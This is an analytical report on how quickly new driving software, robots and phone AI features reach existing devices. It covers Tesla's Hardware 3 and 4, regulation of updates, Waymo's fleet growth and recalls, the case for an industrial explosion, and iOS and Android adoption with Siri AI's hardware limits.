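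Elluswamy said that v14 Lite would have "basically all the features" of v14 on Hardware 4. Versions with the same features can still differ in how often the driver has to step in, so a list of features is a poor measure of what the smaller model lost. Reports of Hardware 3 computers overheating with v14 Lite appeared in August, so even the smaller model seems to strain the old computer.

The gap widened with v15, which runs only on Hardware 4. Tesla says v15 does 25 times better than the previous version on a measure of critical interventions, but 凤凰网 points out that the company has not published the mileage behind that figure. Musk has neither promised v15 for Hardware 3 nor ruled it out.

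Other carmakers may face the same problem soon. The research firm Counterpoint expects Chinese cars built between 2022 and 2024 with Nvidia's Orin-X chip to reach a similar limit in 2028 or 2029. Their computers would then get major updates for only four to seven years, while the cars may stay on the road for twenty.

### Replacing the computer or the car

In April 2026 Tesla offered FSD buyers a choice between a discount on a car with Hardware 4 and a new computer in their existing car. Replacing the computer also means replacing the cameras, which makes the job harder. Musk said service centres would be far too slow and that Tesla would need "micro factories" in large cities to do the work.

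If Tesla opened 50 of these factories and each converted 20 cars a day, they would convert 1,000 cars a day and take about 11 years to convert all 4 million Hardware 3 cars. That is no faster than waiting for owners to replace them. But according to an estimate that WinFuture cites, only about 300,000 Hardware 3 owners bought FSD, and the factories could convert those cars in 10 months. Those owners paid Tesla between $2.4 billion and $4.5 billion for FSD, based on the price range of $8,000 to $15,000 given in 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), a Chinese report on the shareholder meeting.

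Tesla has since backed away from the conversions. In July Musk said that it would be "financially sensible at some point" to upgrade the cars, but with a newer chip that Tesla had not yet produced. Before the earnings call on 21 October, shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place. Tesla's head of investor relations skipped it and read out nine others, including some that ranked lower (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In December Musk told a shareholder that owners would be able to move their FSD package to a new Tesla and get a discount. He gave no amount, date or conditions, and announced no conversions.

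An owner who accepts this offer gets the new software by replacing the car, the slow process that the update was supposed to avoid.

Hardware 4 might also turn out to be too weak. No customer's car with Hardware 4 can drive unsupervised yet, and Tesla has already planned successors. Electrek (2026) drew the parallel with Hardware 3 in April, when Tesla announced an improved chip for 2027. However, Tesla's own robotaxis are Model Y cars that already run the software Tesla plans to give customers. That is better evidence for Hardware 4 than Tesla had for Hardware 3 in 2019, but it comes from a small number of cars in a few areas.

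### Rules on updates

Rules on new driving software differ widely between countries. The United States does not require approval for it. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order a recall if something goes wrong. This helps explain why Tesla releases new versions in North America first.

Before a carmaker can update cars' software in Europe, it needs a certificate under UN Regulation No. 156 showing that it has a system for managing updates. It has to record which software each type of car runs, check before every update whether the change affects anything regulators have approved, and tell owners what the update does. If an update affects an approved function, such as steering, the carmaker needs a new or extended approval before sending it. The car must also be able to return to the earlier version or to a safe state if installation fails. In the EU, these rules have applied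 to every new car since July 2024.

The regulation therefore adds little delay to a new music app but a long delay to a new way of steering. FSD also does things that the EU's common rules do not fully cover. In such cases, one member state can approve a technology, and others can accept that approval on their own roads until the EU decides. Schock (2026) writes in *Tesla HW3* that 12 of the 27 member states had accepted the system by early December 2026, and that France's transport minister had promised to vote for EU-wide approval later that month. Approval requires a qualified majority of at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. By that December, North American drivers had been using FSD on city streets for four years.

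China has restricted staged rollouts. In April 2025 its industry ministry told carmakers that they could no longer test unfinished driver assistance on customers, and that they had to test it thoroughly and get approval before releasing it. The ministry acted a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. A rule like this delays the first cars to receive a new version more than the last ones, because a carmaker can still send an approved version to every suitable car within weeks. Tesla switched its system on in China in December 2026, but only for some cars with Hardware 4.

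### How much of Tesla's fleet v15 can reach

Tesla does not publish how many of its cars have Hardware 4, but its sales allow an estimate. Tesla reported delivering 1.81 million cars in 2023, and it delivered about 1.79 million in 2024. Teslarati gives roughly 1.64 million for 2025 and a forecast of 1.69 million for 2026. If a third of the 2023 cars, nearly all the 2024 cars and every car since then had Hardware 4, there were about 5.5 million by the end of November 2026. Adding 4 million cars with Hardware 3 and about 600,000 older ones gives a total fleet of roughly 10 million, ignoring the few that owners have scrapped.

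Usage is harder to estimate. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's account of the shareholder meeting, *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). That is 17% of the fleet, counting all versions of FSD. Subtracting the 300,000 buyers with Hardware 3 leaves at most 1.4 million with Hardware 4. If about half of all Hardware 4 cars are in countries that allow FSD, about half of the Hardware 4 owners who could use FSD pay for it.

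The table applies the reach formula to v15, assuming Tesla completes the wide release in North America and has not yet sent the software elsewhere.

| Factor | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capable (has Hardware 4) | 55% | Estimate from deliveries |
| Updated | 95% | Assumption |
| Permitted (in North America) | 40% | Assumption |
| In use (owner pays for FSD) | 50% | Estimate from paying users, probably too high |
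| Reach | 10% | About 1 million cars |

Reach would be about 5% if the last two shares were each 30%, and 13% if both were 50%. One million cars is about one in 300 of the light vehicles on American roads.

In this estimate, a lack of regulatory approval limits v15's reach more than old computers do. If regulators everywhere allowed v15 and the other shares stayed the same, its reach would rise from 10% to about 26%. Giving new computers to the 300,000 Hardware 3 owners who bought FSD would add 3 percentage points at most.

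The capable share of Tesla's fleet, meaning cars with Hardware 4, grew from about 10% at the end of 2023 to about 50% in the second half of 2026, in roughly two and a half years. Replacement alone would have taken four years, even if cars lasted only 10 years. The share rose faster because Tesla's fleet nearly doubled over this period and almost all the added cars had the new computer. A carmaker with steady sales and an old fleet would have to wait much longer.

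For unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, the permitted share is 0% because drivers using v15 have to keep watching the road. Reach is therefore still zero, whatever the other three shares are. Elluswamy said in October that the first customers would get unsupervised driving around the second quarter of 2027. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* that Tesla also wants to let owners add their Model Ys to its robotaxi service at about that time, but has not explained how earnings or insurance would work.

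Tesla could release unsupervised driving in a few cities first, as it did with its robotaxis. If those cities had 5% of all Hardware 4 cars, and half the owners there paid for FSD, unsupervised driving would reach about 130,000 cars, or little more than 1% of Tesla's fleet. As more cities allowed it, Tesla could add the cars there within days, because they would already have the computers and most of the software.

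## Robotaxis and robots: building a new fleet

A company can also leave existing cars as they are and add a small number of robotaxis, which drive themselves with nobody at the wheel and can run day and night. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 11,400 miles for every light vehicle. At 30 miles an hour, the average car is in use for about one hour a day. If each robotaxi replaces several private cars' worth of driving, the share of miles that software drives can grow faster than the share of cars that can drive themselves.

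### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It rarely publishes the size of its fleet, but it must tell NHTSA how many cars each recall covers, and several recalls covered every car that could drive without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives 1,212 cars for November 2024, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives 3,067 for November 2025. By November 2026 there were 4,488, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The fleet grew by 153% in the first year and 46% in the second.

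Waymo's paid rides rose tenfold, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. With about 3,800 cars, the March 2026 figure works out to around 19 rides per car per day. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November 2026 a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million".

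California's figures are more precise because the state's utilities commission collects them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But weekly rides in September were only 8% above their April peak.

Waymo has expanded to new cities faster than it has added cars. Its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) listed six metropolitan areas in February. By September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) counted 15, possibly because they drew the city limits differently.

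Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could step in. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that in the spring of 2026 the service still ran only in Austin, and few of its cars operated without that employee. It has since expanded to a few more areas, still with few cars. Tesla's advantage is its factories. At the 1.69 million deliveries forecast for 2026, it builds more cars in a day than Waymo has in its fleet. Tesla could build a large robotaxi fleet quickly if its software could drive without supervision and regulators allowed it.

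### How many robotaxis would replace a tenth of American driving

A tenth of American driving is 330 billion miles a year, and about 29 million private cars make up a tenth of the fleet. Robotaxis would need fewer cars to cover the same distance, but they also drive empty, on the way to the next passenger or to a charger. Empty miles replace nobody's driving, so

robotaxis needed = miles to replace ÷ (miles per robotaxi per year × share of miles with a passenger)

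Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and the company put the total at more than 270 million by the end of June. That is about 50 million miles in three months, or about 53,000 miles per car per year for a fleet of some 3,800 cars. The real number may be a little higher, because Waymo's safety data cover only five of its metropolitan areas. A machine-written forecast by FutureSearch gives 6 million miles a week for late November, or about 70,000 per car per year. The forecast is a weaker source, but the increase is consistent with the return of longer trips in the California data.

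Waymo's cars drove 41.1% of their California miles without a passenger in the second quarter of 2026 and 47.9% in the third. The table assumes that the rest of the country is similar. Its last row shows a hypothetical fleet that is much better run.

| | Miles per robotaxi per year | Share with a passenger | Robotaxis needed | Private cars each one replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, spring 2026 | 53,000 | 59% | 10.6 million | 2.7 |
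| Waymo, autumn 2026 | 70,000 | 52% | 9.0 million | 3.2 |
| Hypothetical | 100,000 | 80% | 4.1 million | 7.0 |

Based on Waymo's autumn figures, 9 million robotaxis could do the work of 29 million private cars. They would drive about 630 billion miles to replace 330 billion miles of private driving, so traffic would grow.

Even 9 million may be too few, because many people travel at the same hours. In a fleet large enough for the morning rush, many cars would sit idle by late morning. Waymo can choose to stay small enough to keep its cars busy, but a service that carried a tenth of all travel would have to serve commuters too. Pooled rides would reduce the number of cars needed, though they are slower for passengers.

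### How long that would take

Waymo's cars now drive about 0.01% of American miles. Growing from 4,488 robotaxis to 9 million would multiply the fleet by about 2,000, and the time this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach 9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | Waymo, November 2025 to November 2026 | 20 |
| 153% | Waymo, November 2024 to November 2025 | 8 |
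| About 300% | Waymo's reported plan for 2027 | 5.5 |

The last row is based on *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), which reports that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from 4,000 in October 2026. Stumpf adds that Waymo hoped to have 8,000 by the end of 2026. To do that, it would have to add about 3,500 cars in the last six weeks of the year, two and a half times as many as it added in the previous twelve months.

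No company sustains such growth rates until it has millions of cars, so these times are the minimum for each rate. Going from 10% to 50% of miles would be harder still, because it would take another 36 million robotaxis at the same utilisation and Americans buy only about 16 million new vehicles a year. If every one of those were a robotaxi, the increase would take a little over two years, which falls between the one year that would count as abrupt and the four years that mark gradual spread.

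Heavy use also wears cars out. A robotaxi driven 70,000 miles a year reaches 350,000 miles in five years. If that is its working life, a fleet of 9 million needs 1.8 million new cars a year to stay the same size. But the company gets new sensors and computers into its whole fleet in about five years, compared with around two decades for the cars American drivers own.

### What holds growth back

Money does not seem to be the limit yet. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. The debt alone comes to more than $300,000 for each of the 16,000 cars it wants to add. But even if a robotaxi with all its sensors cost $60,000, a fleet of 9 million would cost $540 billion, before any depots or chargers.

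Waymo buys its cars from other manufacturers and fits them with its sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. It has been adding vans from the Chinese maker Zeekr to its fleet of ageing Jaguars, and Hyundai says it will build "tens of thousands" of cars for the company. Waymo could therefore find it easier to get cars in 2027.

Permission is less predictable. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved an expansion into 18 counties. In November the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones, calling this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it operates (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). California rides had also fallen during an earlier pause, from May to July. The cars still had the hardware and software, but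 the permitted share for freeways had dropped to zero.

Limited demand may also be slowing growth. Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. If the fleet did outgrow demand, adding cars will lower the utilisation that makes robotaxis worth having.

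A robotaxi service also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and others to help when a car is stuck. Waymo's remote staff helped 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California in the third quarter, the same rate as in the second. At that rate, a fleet driving 630 billion miles a year would need help about 3 billion times. If each intervention took two minutes, that would be work for about 50,000 full-time staff, plus those waiting for the next call. This is still far fewer people than the millions of drivers the fleet would replace.

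### Software in a fleet with one owner

Hyundai and Kia needed owners to visit a dealer to get the anti-theft software, and after most of a year only 30% of cars had it. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it needs nobody's consent to update them. The table shows how long four changes took to reach every affected car.

| Fault | Cars | Time from first car to last |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting chains and gates | 1,212 | 7 weeks (November to December 2024) |
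| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 days (November 2025) |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Same day (April 2026), limits on where and when cars drive |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 days (June 2026) |

The figures for floods and construction zones come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). No car went to a workshop for any of these recalls. Waymo filed the recall for chains and gates in May 2025, more than four months after the last car had received the fix.

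In the school-bus case, an update also caused the fault. Waymo had long programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software now classed them as blocking the bus. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September and began sending a fix on 5 November. Nobody was hurt, but the police issued 12 citations. An update can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, so Waymo releases even urgent fixes in stages.

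Waymo can send software to its fleet in days, but it has spent months working on software that handles every roadworks layout. Every car had the June fix for the construction-zone fault within two weeks, yet Waymo recorded 11 more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. It then took the cars off freeways, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

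### Robots already at work

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use in factories at the end of 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. New robots made up nearly 12% of the stock, about twice the share for cars in America. The federation assumes that every robot is retired after exactly 12 years, so the real stock includes some older machines.

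Most of these robots are arms that stand in one place and repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. One way better AI can improve them is by planning the work of many robots together, which needs no change to the machines. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had a million robots in its warehouses, and that a new AI model would cut their travel time by 10%, which would let the same robots do more work.

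AI can also let an arm handle unfamiliar objects, such as mixed parts in a bin, or follow instructions in ordinary language. Many arms need a camera, a new gripper and a computer, as well as software, to do this. Some old controllers cannot take new commands fast enough for an outside program to steer the arm. A retrofit is cheaper than a new robot, but an engineer has to do it on site, one machine at a time.

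A software update cannot equip an industrial robot arm with legs, wheels, or a hand that can fold laundry and plug in a cable. Arms built to work behind safety fences also lack the sensors to work among people. Homes, hospitals, building sites and most small workshops therefore need new robots, and manufacturers have barely started making them. The research firm Omdia put world shipments of humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like a person, at about 13,000 in 2025, while IDC put them at about 18,000. That is around 3% of yearly industrial robot installations. Many of the buyers were laboratories and showrooms.

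### The case for an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that robot production could grow far faster than any industry has before. In their account, AI that can do all mental work first directs human workers, making them much more productive. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that such a system could double in size about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. At one doubling a year, a stock of robots grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

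The economic reasoning follows from the production equation y = F(k, l). If a country doubles its machines k while its workers l stay the same, output less than doubles, because there are too few people to run the new machines. This is why piling up equipment alone has never produced explosive growth. If robots can do the workers' jobs, factories can make l as well as k, and doubling both doubles output. Capital then grows at the rate

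growth = s × (y/k) − δ

where s is the share of output that goes back into new machines and δ is again the rate of wear.

In rich countries capital is worth about three times yearly output, so it produces about a third of its own value each year. If half of output went into new machines and 5% of them wore out each year, capital would grow by about 12% a year and double in six years. That would be extraordinary, but much slower than doubling every year. To double yearly at the same rate of investment, capital would have to produce about one and a half times its own value each year, more than four times what it produces now.

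Robots could close much of that gap by working longer hours. A factory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 produces about four times as much from the same buildings. A robot economy would also need fewer houses and offices, which make up a large part of today's capital. However, steelworks and chip factories already run day and night, so robots would gain little there, and an economy that is copying itself needs a lot of steel and chips.

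Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has argued that car factories could switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, at around 1.5 tonnes each. That is the weight of more than 2 billion 60-kilogram robots. Robots need more precise parts per kilogram, but even a tenth of that number would be 200 million a year. In an earlier switch of this kind, American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1939 to 96,000 in 1944, partly in converted car plants.

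The incentive to build robots could be very large. If a robot costs $20,000 and does work worth $10 an hour for 5,000 hours a year, it earns back its price in about five months. Investors would then pay for as many as factories could make.

All of this assumes a robot that can do the work, and nobody sells one yet. Until robots have reliable hands, more factories would only produce machines that nobody needs. Humanoids also depend on precision screws, gears and rare-earth magnets, much of whose supply comes from China. Robots alone can't expand robot production, which also needs more mines, power stations and chip plants and can grow only as fast as the slowest of these.

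Waymo has a working robotaxi, willing customers and $21 billion in new funding, yet its fleet grew by only 46% in the past year. American aircraft production grew faster during the war, by an average of 75% a year. A robot behind a factory fence needs far less permission than a car among pedestrians, so the early stages of an industrial explosion, in which robots build robots, could meet fewer legal delays than robotaxis have. Robots in shops and homes would meet more delays than those in factories.

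Even very fast growth takes years to build a large fleet from such a small base. If humanoid output doubled every year from 15,000 in 2025, it would pass a million a year in 2032, and in 2033 humanoids would outnumber the industrial robots that were in use in 2024. If output grew fivefold each year instead, it would pass a million a year in 2028.

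## Smartphones: fast updates, slower AI features

Robotaxis and robots can spread only as fast as companies build them. Billions of people already carry smartphones, and phone makers have updated the software on these phones over the air for about fifteen years. Apple can get a new version of its operating system onto most iPhones within three months, while a new version of Android takes years to reach most Android phones. The most advanced AI features on both need hardware that older phones lack.

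### Apple's updates

Apple released iOS 26, that year's iPhone operating system, on 15 September 2025. After 150 days, on 12 February 2026, 66% of iPhones ran it, according to the official count in 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By 7 June the share was 79%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). The previous two versions spread at about the same pace.

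Some of the other 21% could not run iOS 26 because Apple had dropped support for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, all from 2018. All iPhones introduced in the previous four years could run it, and 86% of them had it in June.

How quickly iOS updates spread depends mostly on Apple. In *The iOS 26 Adoption Rate Is Not Bizarrely Low* (Daring Fireball, 2026), the Apple commentator John Gruber argues that the great majority of owners let their phones update automatically, and that Apple pushed iOS 26 out more slowly than usual because it was a bigger and buggier change. Apple was also cautious with iOS 27. It released the update on 14 September 2026, but until 8 October the settings menu listed it in a small section below an update to iOS 26.

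iOS 27 spread quickly once Apple moved it to the top of the menu. TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), which draws on data from apps, put its share at 36% at the end of October. Vaculík's Czech article *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (2026), which uses the same data, put it at 60.7% by 3 December. At that pace, iOS 27 passed 50% in mid-November, so its climb from 10% to 50% took at most two months, which is abrupt by the one-year threshold.

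### Why Android takes longer

Google released Android 16 on 10 June 2025, but on 1 December only 7.5% of Android devices ran it, according to Schoon's *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update*. It did not become the most common version until 2026, when it had 25.4% of devices, as Sharma reports in *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026). Android 17 was on 1%, fewer than still ran Android 8.1, which dates from 2017. Kurfürst's *Android 17 běží jen na 1 % mobilů* (2026) dates the 25.4% and 1% figures to 19 October, four months after Google had sent Android 17 to its own Pixel phones.

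| Version | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 18 | 68% after 4 months | 82% after 9 months |
| iOS 26 | 66% after 5 months | 79% after 9 months |
| iOS 27 | 61% after under 3 months | |
| Android 16 | 7.5% after 6 months | 25% after 16 months |
| Android 17 | 1% after 4 months | |

Apple designs the iPhone, its main chip and its operating system, so it can test a new version of iOS on a few dozen models and offer it to all of them on the same day. Google publishes Android, and other companies then have to adapt it. Chip suppliers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek update the low-level software that lets Android work with their chips. Phone makers add their own design and apps, and test the result on every model they want to update. In some countries mobile carriers test the update too. A delay at any of these companies holds up everyone after it, and makers of cheap phones often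 decide the work is not worth doing.

Samsung, the largest Android maker, released its first Android 16 update in September 2025, three months after Google. It had been even slower with Android 15. Heise's *Version distribution* (2025) explains that Android 15 was on only 4.5% of devices at the start of April 2025, about half a year after its release, because Samsung did not begin its main rollout until 7 April.

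Newer versions of Android spread as people buy new phones. Android 14 or later ran on 44% of devices in December 2025 and 56% in October 2026, so it passed half in about May 2026, more than two and a half years after Google released Android 14. Owners now replace their phones about every four years, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in iClarified's *Nearly 1 in 4 Active Smartphones Worldwide Is an iPhone* (2026). If they replaced a quarter of all phones each year at random, and every new phone had Android 14 or later, the share would grow by about 12 or 13 percentage points a year when it is near half. It actually grew by about 14 points a year, so updates to existing phones seem to have added very little by then.

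### How Google gets round the phone makers

Google has responded by moving as much as it can out of the operating system. It updates its own apps, such as Maps and the Gemini assistant, through the Play Store. Google Play services, a background app, supplies other apps with functions such as location and sign-in, and Google updates it without asking the phone's maker. Since Android 10, Google has also been able to replace some parts of the system this way, including the code that handles video and audio files.

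Google can give a five-year-old phone a new translation feature or a security fix in weeks, even if the phone will never get another version of Android. It cannot change the software that works directly with the chip, or the phone maker's own design. Android's version numbers have become a poor guide to what a phone can do. Heise's *New numbers on version distribution* reports that Google now plans to release new features several times a year, which may soon make them a worse guide.

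### How the counts differ

Apple counts iPhones that made a transaction on the App Store on a single day. A phone used only for calls may not be counted, so the figures probably favour phones whose owners keep them up to date. Apple updates these figures only about twice a year, according to Daring Fireball's *Let’s Keep an Eye on Apple’s Own iOS Adoption Numbers* (2026), and has not yet published any for iOS 27. Google counts devices that contacted the Play Store within seven days, which leaves out most phones in China, where the store is not available.

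Outside estimates fill the gaps, but each is biased. TelemetryDeck collects data from more than 10,000 apps with over 10 million monthly users. The company warns that many of these apps come from small developers, that their users tend to be more technical, and that its data come mostly from American and European apps. The effect is large on Android, where TelemetryDeck's *Android Version Market Share in 2025* (2025) put Android 16 at 35% at the end of November 2025, nearly five times Google's figure. A poll of technology enthusiasts was even further from Google's data. In Walker's *Survey says nearly 3 in 5 readers are already on Android 17* (2026), 58% of respondents said they had Android 17, which Google found on 1% of devices.

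StatCounter, which measures website visits, made a different mistake. It relies on browsers to report which system a phone runs, but Apple had changed Safari so that an iPhone with iOS 26 still reported iOS 18. StatCounter therefore counted many updated phones as not updated, as it admitted to Heise (*iOS 26 Usage*). When it fixed the error in January 2026, its figure for iOS 26 rose to 52.6%, close to TelemetryDeck's 54.8%, according to Cult of Mac.

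### Which iPhones get Siri AI

The main new feature of iOS 27 is Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. It can answer questions from the web, hold a conversation, find things in the owner's messages, emails and photos, and carry out tasks in other apps. iOS 27 runs on every iPhone since the iPhone 11 of 2019, but Apple (2026) limits Siri AI to the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and later models. A few functions need a larger model that runs on the phone itself and requires 12 GB of memory. Only three iPhones had that much when Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026.

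The table uses the compatibility list in MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* The third column is an illustration that assumes iOS and the owner's open apps take up 5 GB.

| iPhones | Memory | Room left for an AI model | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 to iPhone 15 and 15 Plus | 3 to 6 GB | 1 GB at most | iOS 27 without Siri AI |
| iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models, iPhone 17 and 17e | 8 GB | 3 GB | Siri AI |
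| iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, iPhone Air | 12 GB | 7 GB | Siri AI with more expressive voices and more accurate dictation |

### Why memory sets the cut-off

A model's size in memory is its number of weights times the space each one takes. In 2024 Apple described an iPhone model with about 3 billion weights averaging 3.5 bits each, which comes to 1.3 GB. That fits on a phone with 8 GB of memory, but on a phone with 6 GB it would push other apps out of memory.

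The phone cannot simply leave the model in storage, where photos and apps sit, because it has to read nearly all the weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. The iPhone 15 Pro generated about 30 tokens a second with that model, so it was reading roughly 39 GB of weights a second from memory. Storage delivers perhaps 3 GB a second, enough for about two tokens. Memory speed limits older Teslas for the same reason, but a phone also needs enough free memory to hold the model alongside the other apps its owner is using.

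Memory explains the cut-off better than the AI chip's speed does, as Gizmodo suspected in 2024. Apple allows Siri AI on iPads with the 2020 M1 chip, whose AI unit does 11 trillion operations a second. It excludes the iPhone 15, whose AI unit does 17 trillion but which has only 6 GB of memory.

In the table, going from 8 GB to 12 GB more than doubles the room for a model, because iOS and the apps need no more space than before. That makes 12 GB attractive to Apple's engineers, but it is expensive, and a shortage of memory chips is raising prices. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects the standard iPhone 18 and the cheaper 18e to have 9 GB, according to MacRumors, while the iPhone 18 Pro models and the folding iPhone Duo probably have 12 GB. If only about half of new iPhones have 12 GB, replacement alone cannot bring the larger model to more than about half of all iPhones. About one iPhone in eight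 can run it now, assuming that 12 GB models have made up half of sales since September 2025.

### Functions that run on Apple's servers

Much of Siri AI runs on Apple's own servers, which handle the harder requests. Apple calls this system Private Cloud Compute and says that it does not store the data from those requests. An iPhone 12 could send the same requests, so memory does not explain why Apple excludes it from the server-based features.

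Apple seems never to have answered that question directly. At a public interview with Gruber in June 2024, its executives said that on-device models would run too slowly on older phones to be useful. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the company was trying to sell new iPhones, pointing out that if it were, it could have excluded older iPads and Macs too (MacRumors, *Apple Explains iPhone 15 Pro Requirement for Apple Intelligence*, 2024). Users have since raised the matter on Apple's developer forum. In *Cloud based Siri AI for older devices*, one asks why phones that cannot run the local model could not use the servers. In *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a user asks Apple to run the expressive voices on its servers for phones with 8 GB of memory.

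Apple's description of the design suggests one reason. Siri AI searches the owner's messages and files with an index that stays on the phone, and software on the phone coordinates the work. If a local model has to choose what to send to the servers, a phone without one cannot run Siri AI. Apple could still offer older phones a simpler assistant that answers questions from the web.

Server capacity could be another reason. Apple put new users of Siri AI on a waiting list, which by early November applied only at times of high demand. Later that month, Apple added daily limits to a test version of iOS 27.3 (MacRumors, 2026). Opening the servers to every iPhone that runs iOS 27 could roughly double the number of potential users.

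Another reason may be to sell more phones, though Joswiak denied this, but there is little sign that AI features would increase sales. Counterpoint noted in June 2026 that the iPhone 17 was selling better than its predecessor even though Apple had not yet delivered the new Siri.

### The delay in the European Union

Apple said in June 2026 that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for when it might. The reason is a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says regulators would make the company give any AI assistant direct access to people's private data and control over their other apps, without enough protection. Apple had proposed software that would stand between rival assistants and the phone, and wanted to introduce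 it over 18 months after launching Siri AI.

The European Commission rejected this account. Chan's (2026) *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stopped Apple from launching new products. According to Regnier, Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, during which iPhone users could not have chosen a rival to Siri AI on equal terms. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reports that Apple had not yet built the proposed software and wanted approval before starting.

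The two accounts are more compatible than either side admits. The law allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple is unwilling to meet. The condition covers iPhones and iPads but not Macs, so Apple offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Apple Watch owners there cannot use it, because the watch version needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, and Apple's Tim Cook held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*), but no launch date has followed. Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of AI features, reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU ones about six months later, in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The present delay could last much longer, because Apple would have to build new software or the Commission would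 have to change its position.

### How many iPhones Siri AI can reach

The share of iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence depends on how many capable models Apple has sold since the 15 Pro came out in September 2023. Apple had shipped over 450 million by March 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026). Owners had broken or lost some of these by then, so perhaps 430 million were still in use.

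Counterpoint also says that Samsung has more than a billion active phones, about a fifth of the world's total, and that nearly a quarter of active phones are iPhones. That implies at least 1.2 billion iPhones. If there were 1.25 billion, about 34% of them could run Siri AI in March 2026.

All the iPhones that Apple now makes can run it. If the company sells 240 million a year and owners stop using 15 million capable ones a year, the number of capable iPhones in use grows by 225 million a year, and half of all iPhones will be capable in early 2027. If there are 1.4 billion iPhones instead, that happens in about June 2027.

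A four-year replacement cycle would imply sales of about 310 million iPhones a year, well above the actual 240 million. iPhones stay in use for more than four years because their first owners often sell them or pass them on. Someone who replaces a phone with a second-hand iPhone 13 does not increase the share of phones that can run the AI features.

The share of capable phones probably passed 10% late in 2024, so its climb to 50% will take a little over two years. That is faster than the spread of any car safety feature, but about twelve times slower than the spread of iOS 27. Apple promised the new Siri in 2024, and American buyers who sued over the delay can expect at least $61 per phone, MacRumors reports. The delay gave Apple time to sell more capable phones, and hundreds of millions could already run Siri AI when it arrived.

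The next table applies the reach formula to early December 2026.

| Factor | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capable (iPhone 15 Pro or later) | 45% | Estimate from shipments |
| Updated (runs iOS 27) | 70% | TelemetryDeck's 61%, raised because newer phones update sooner |
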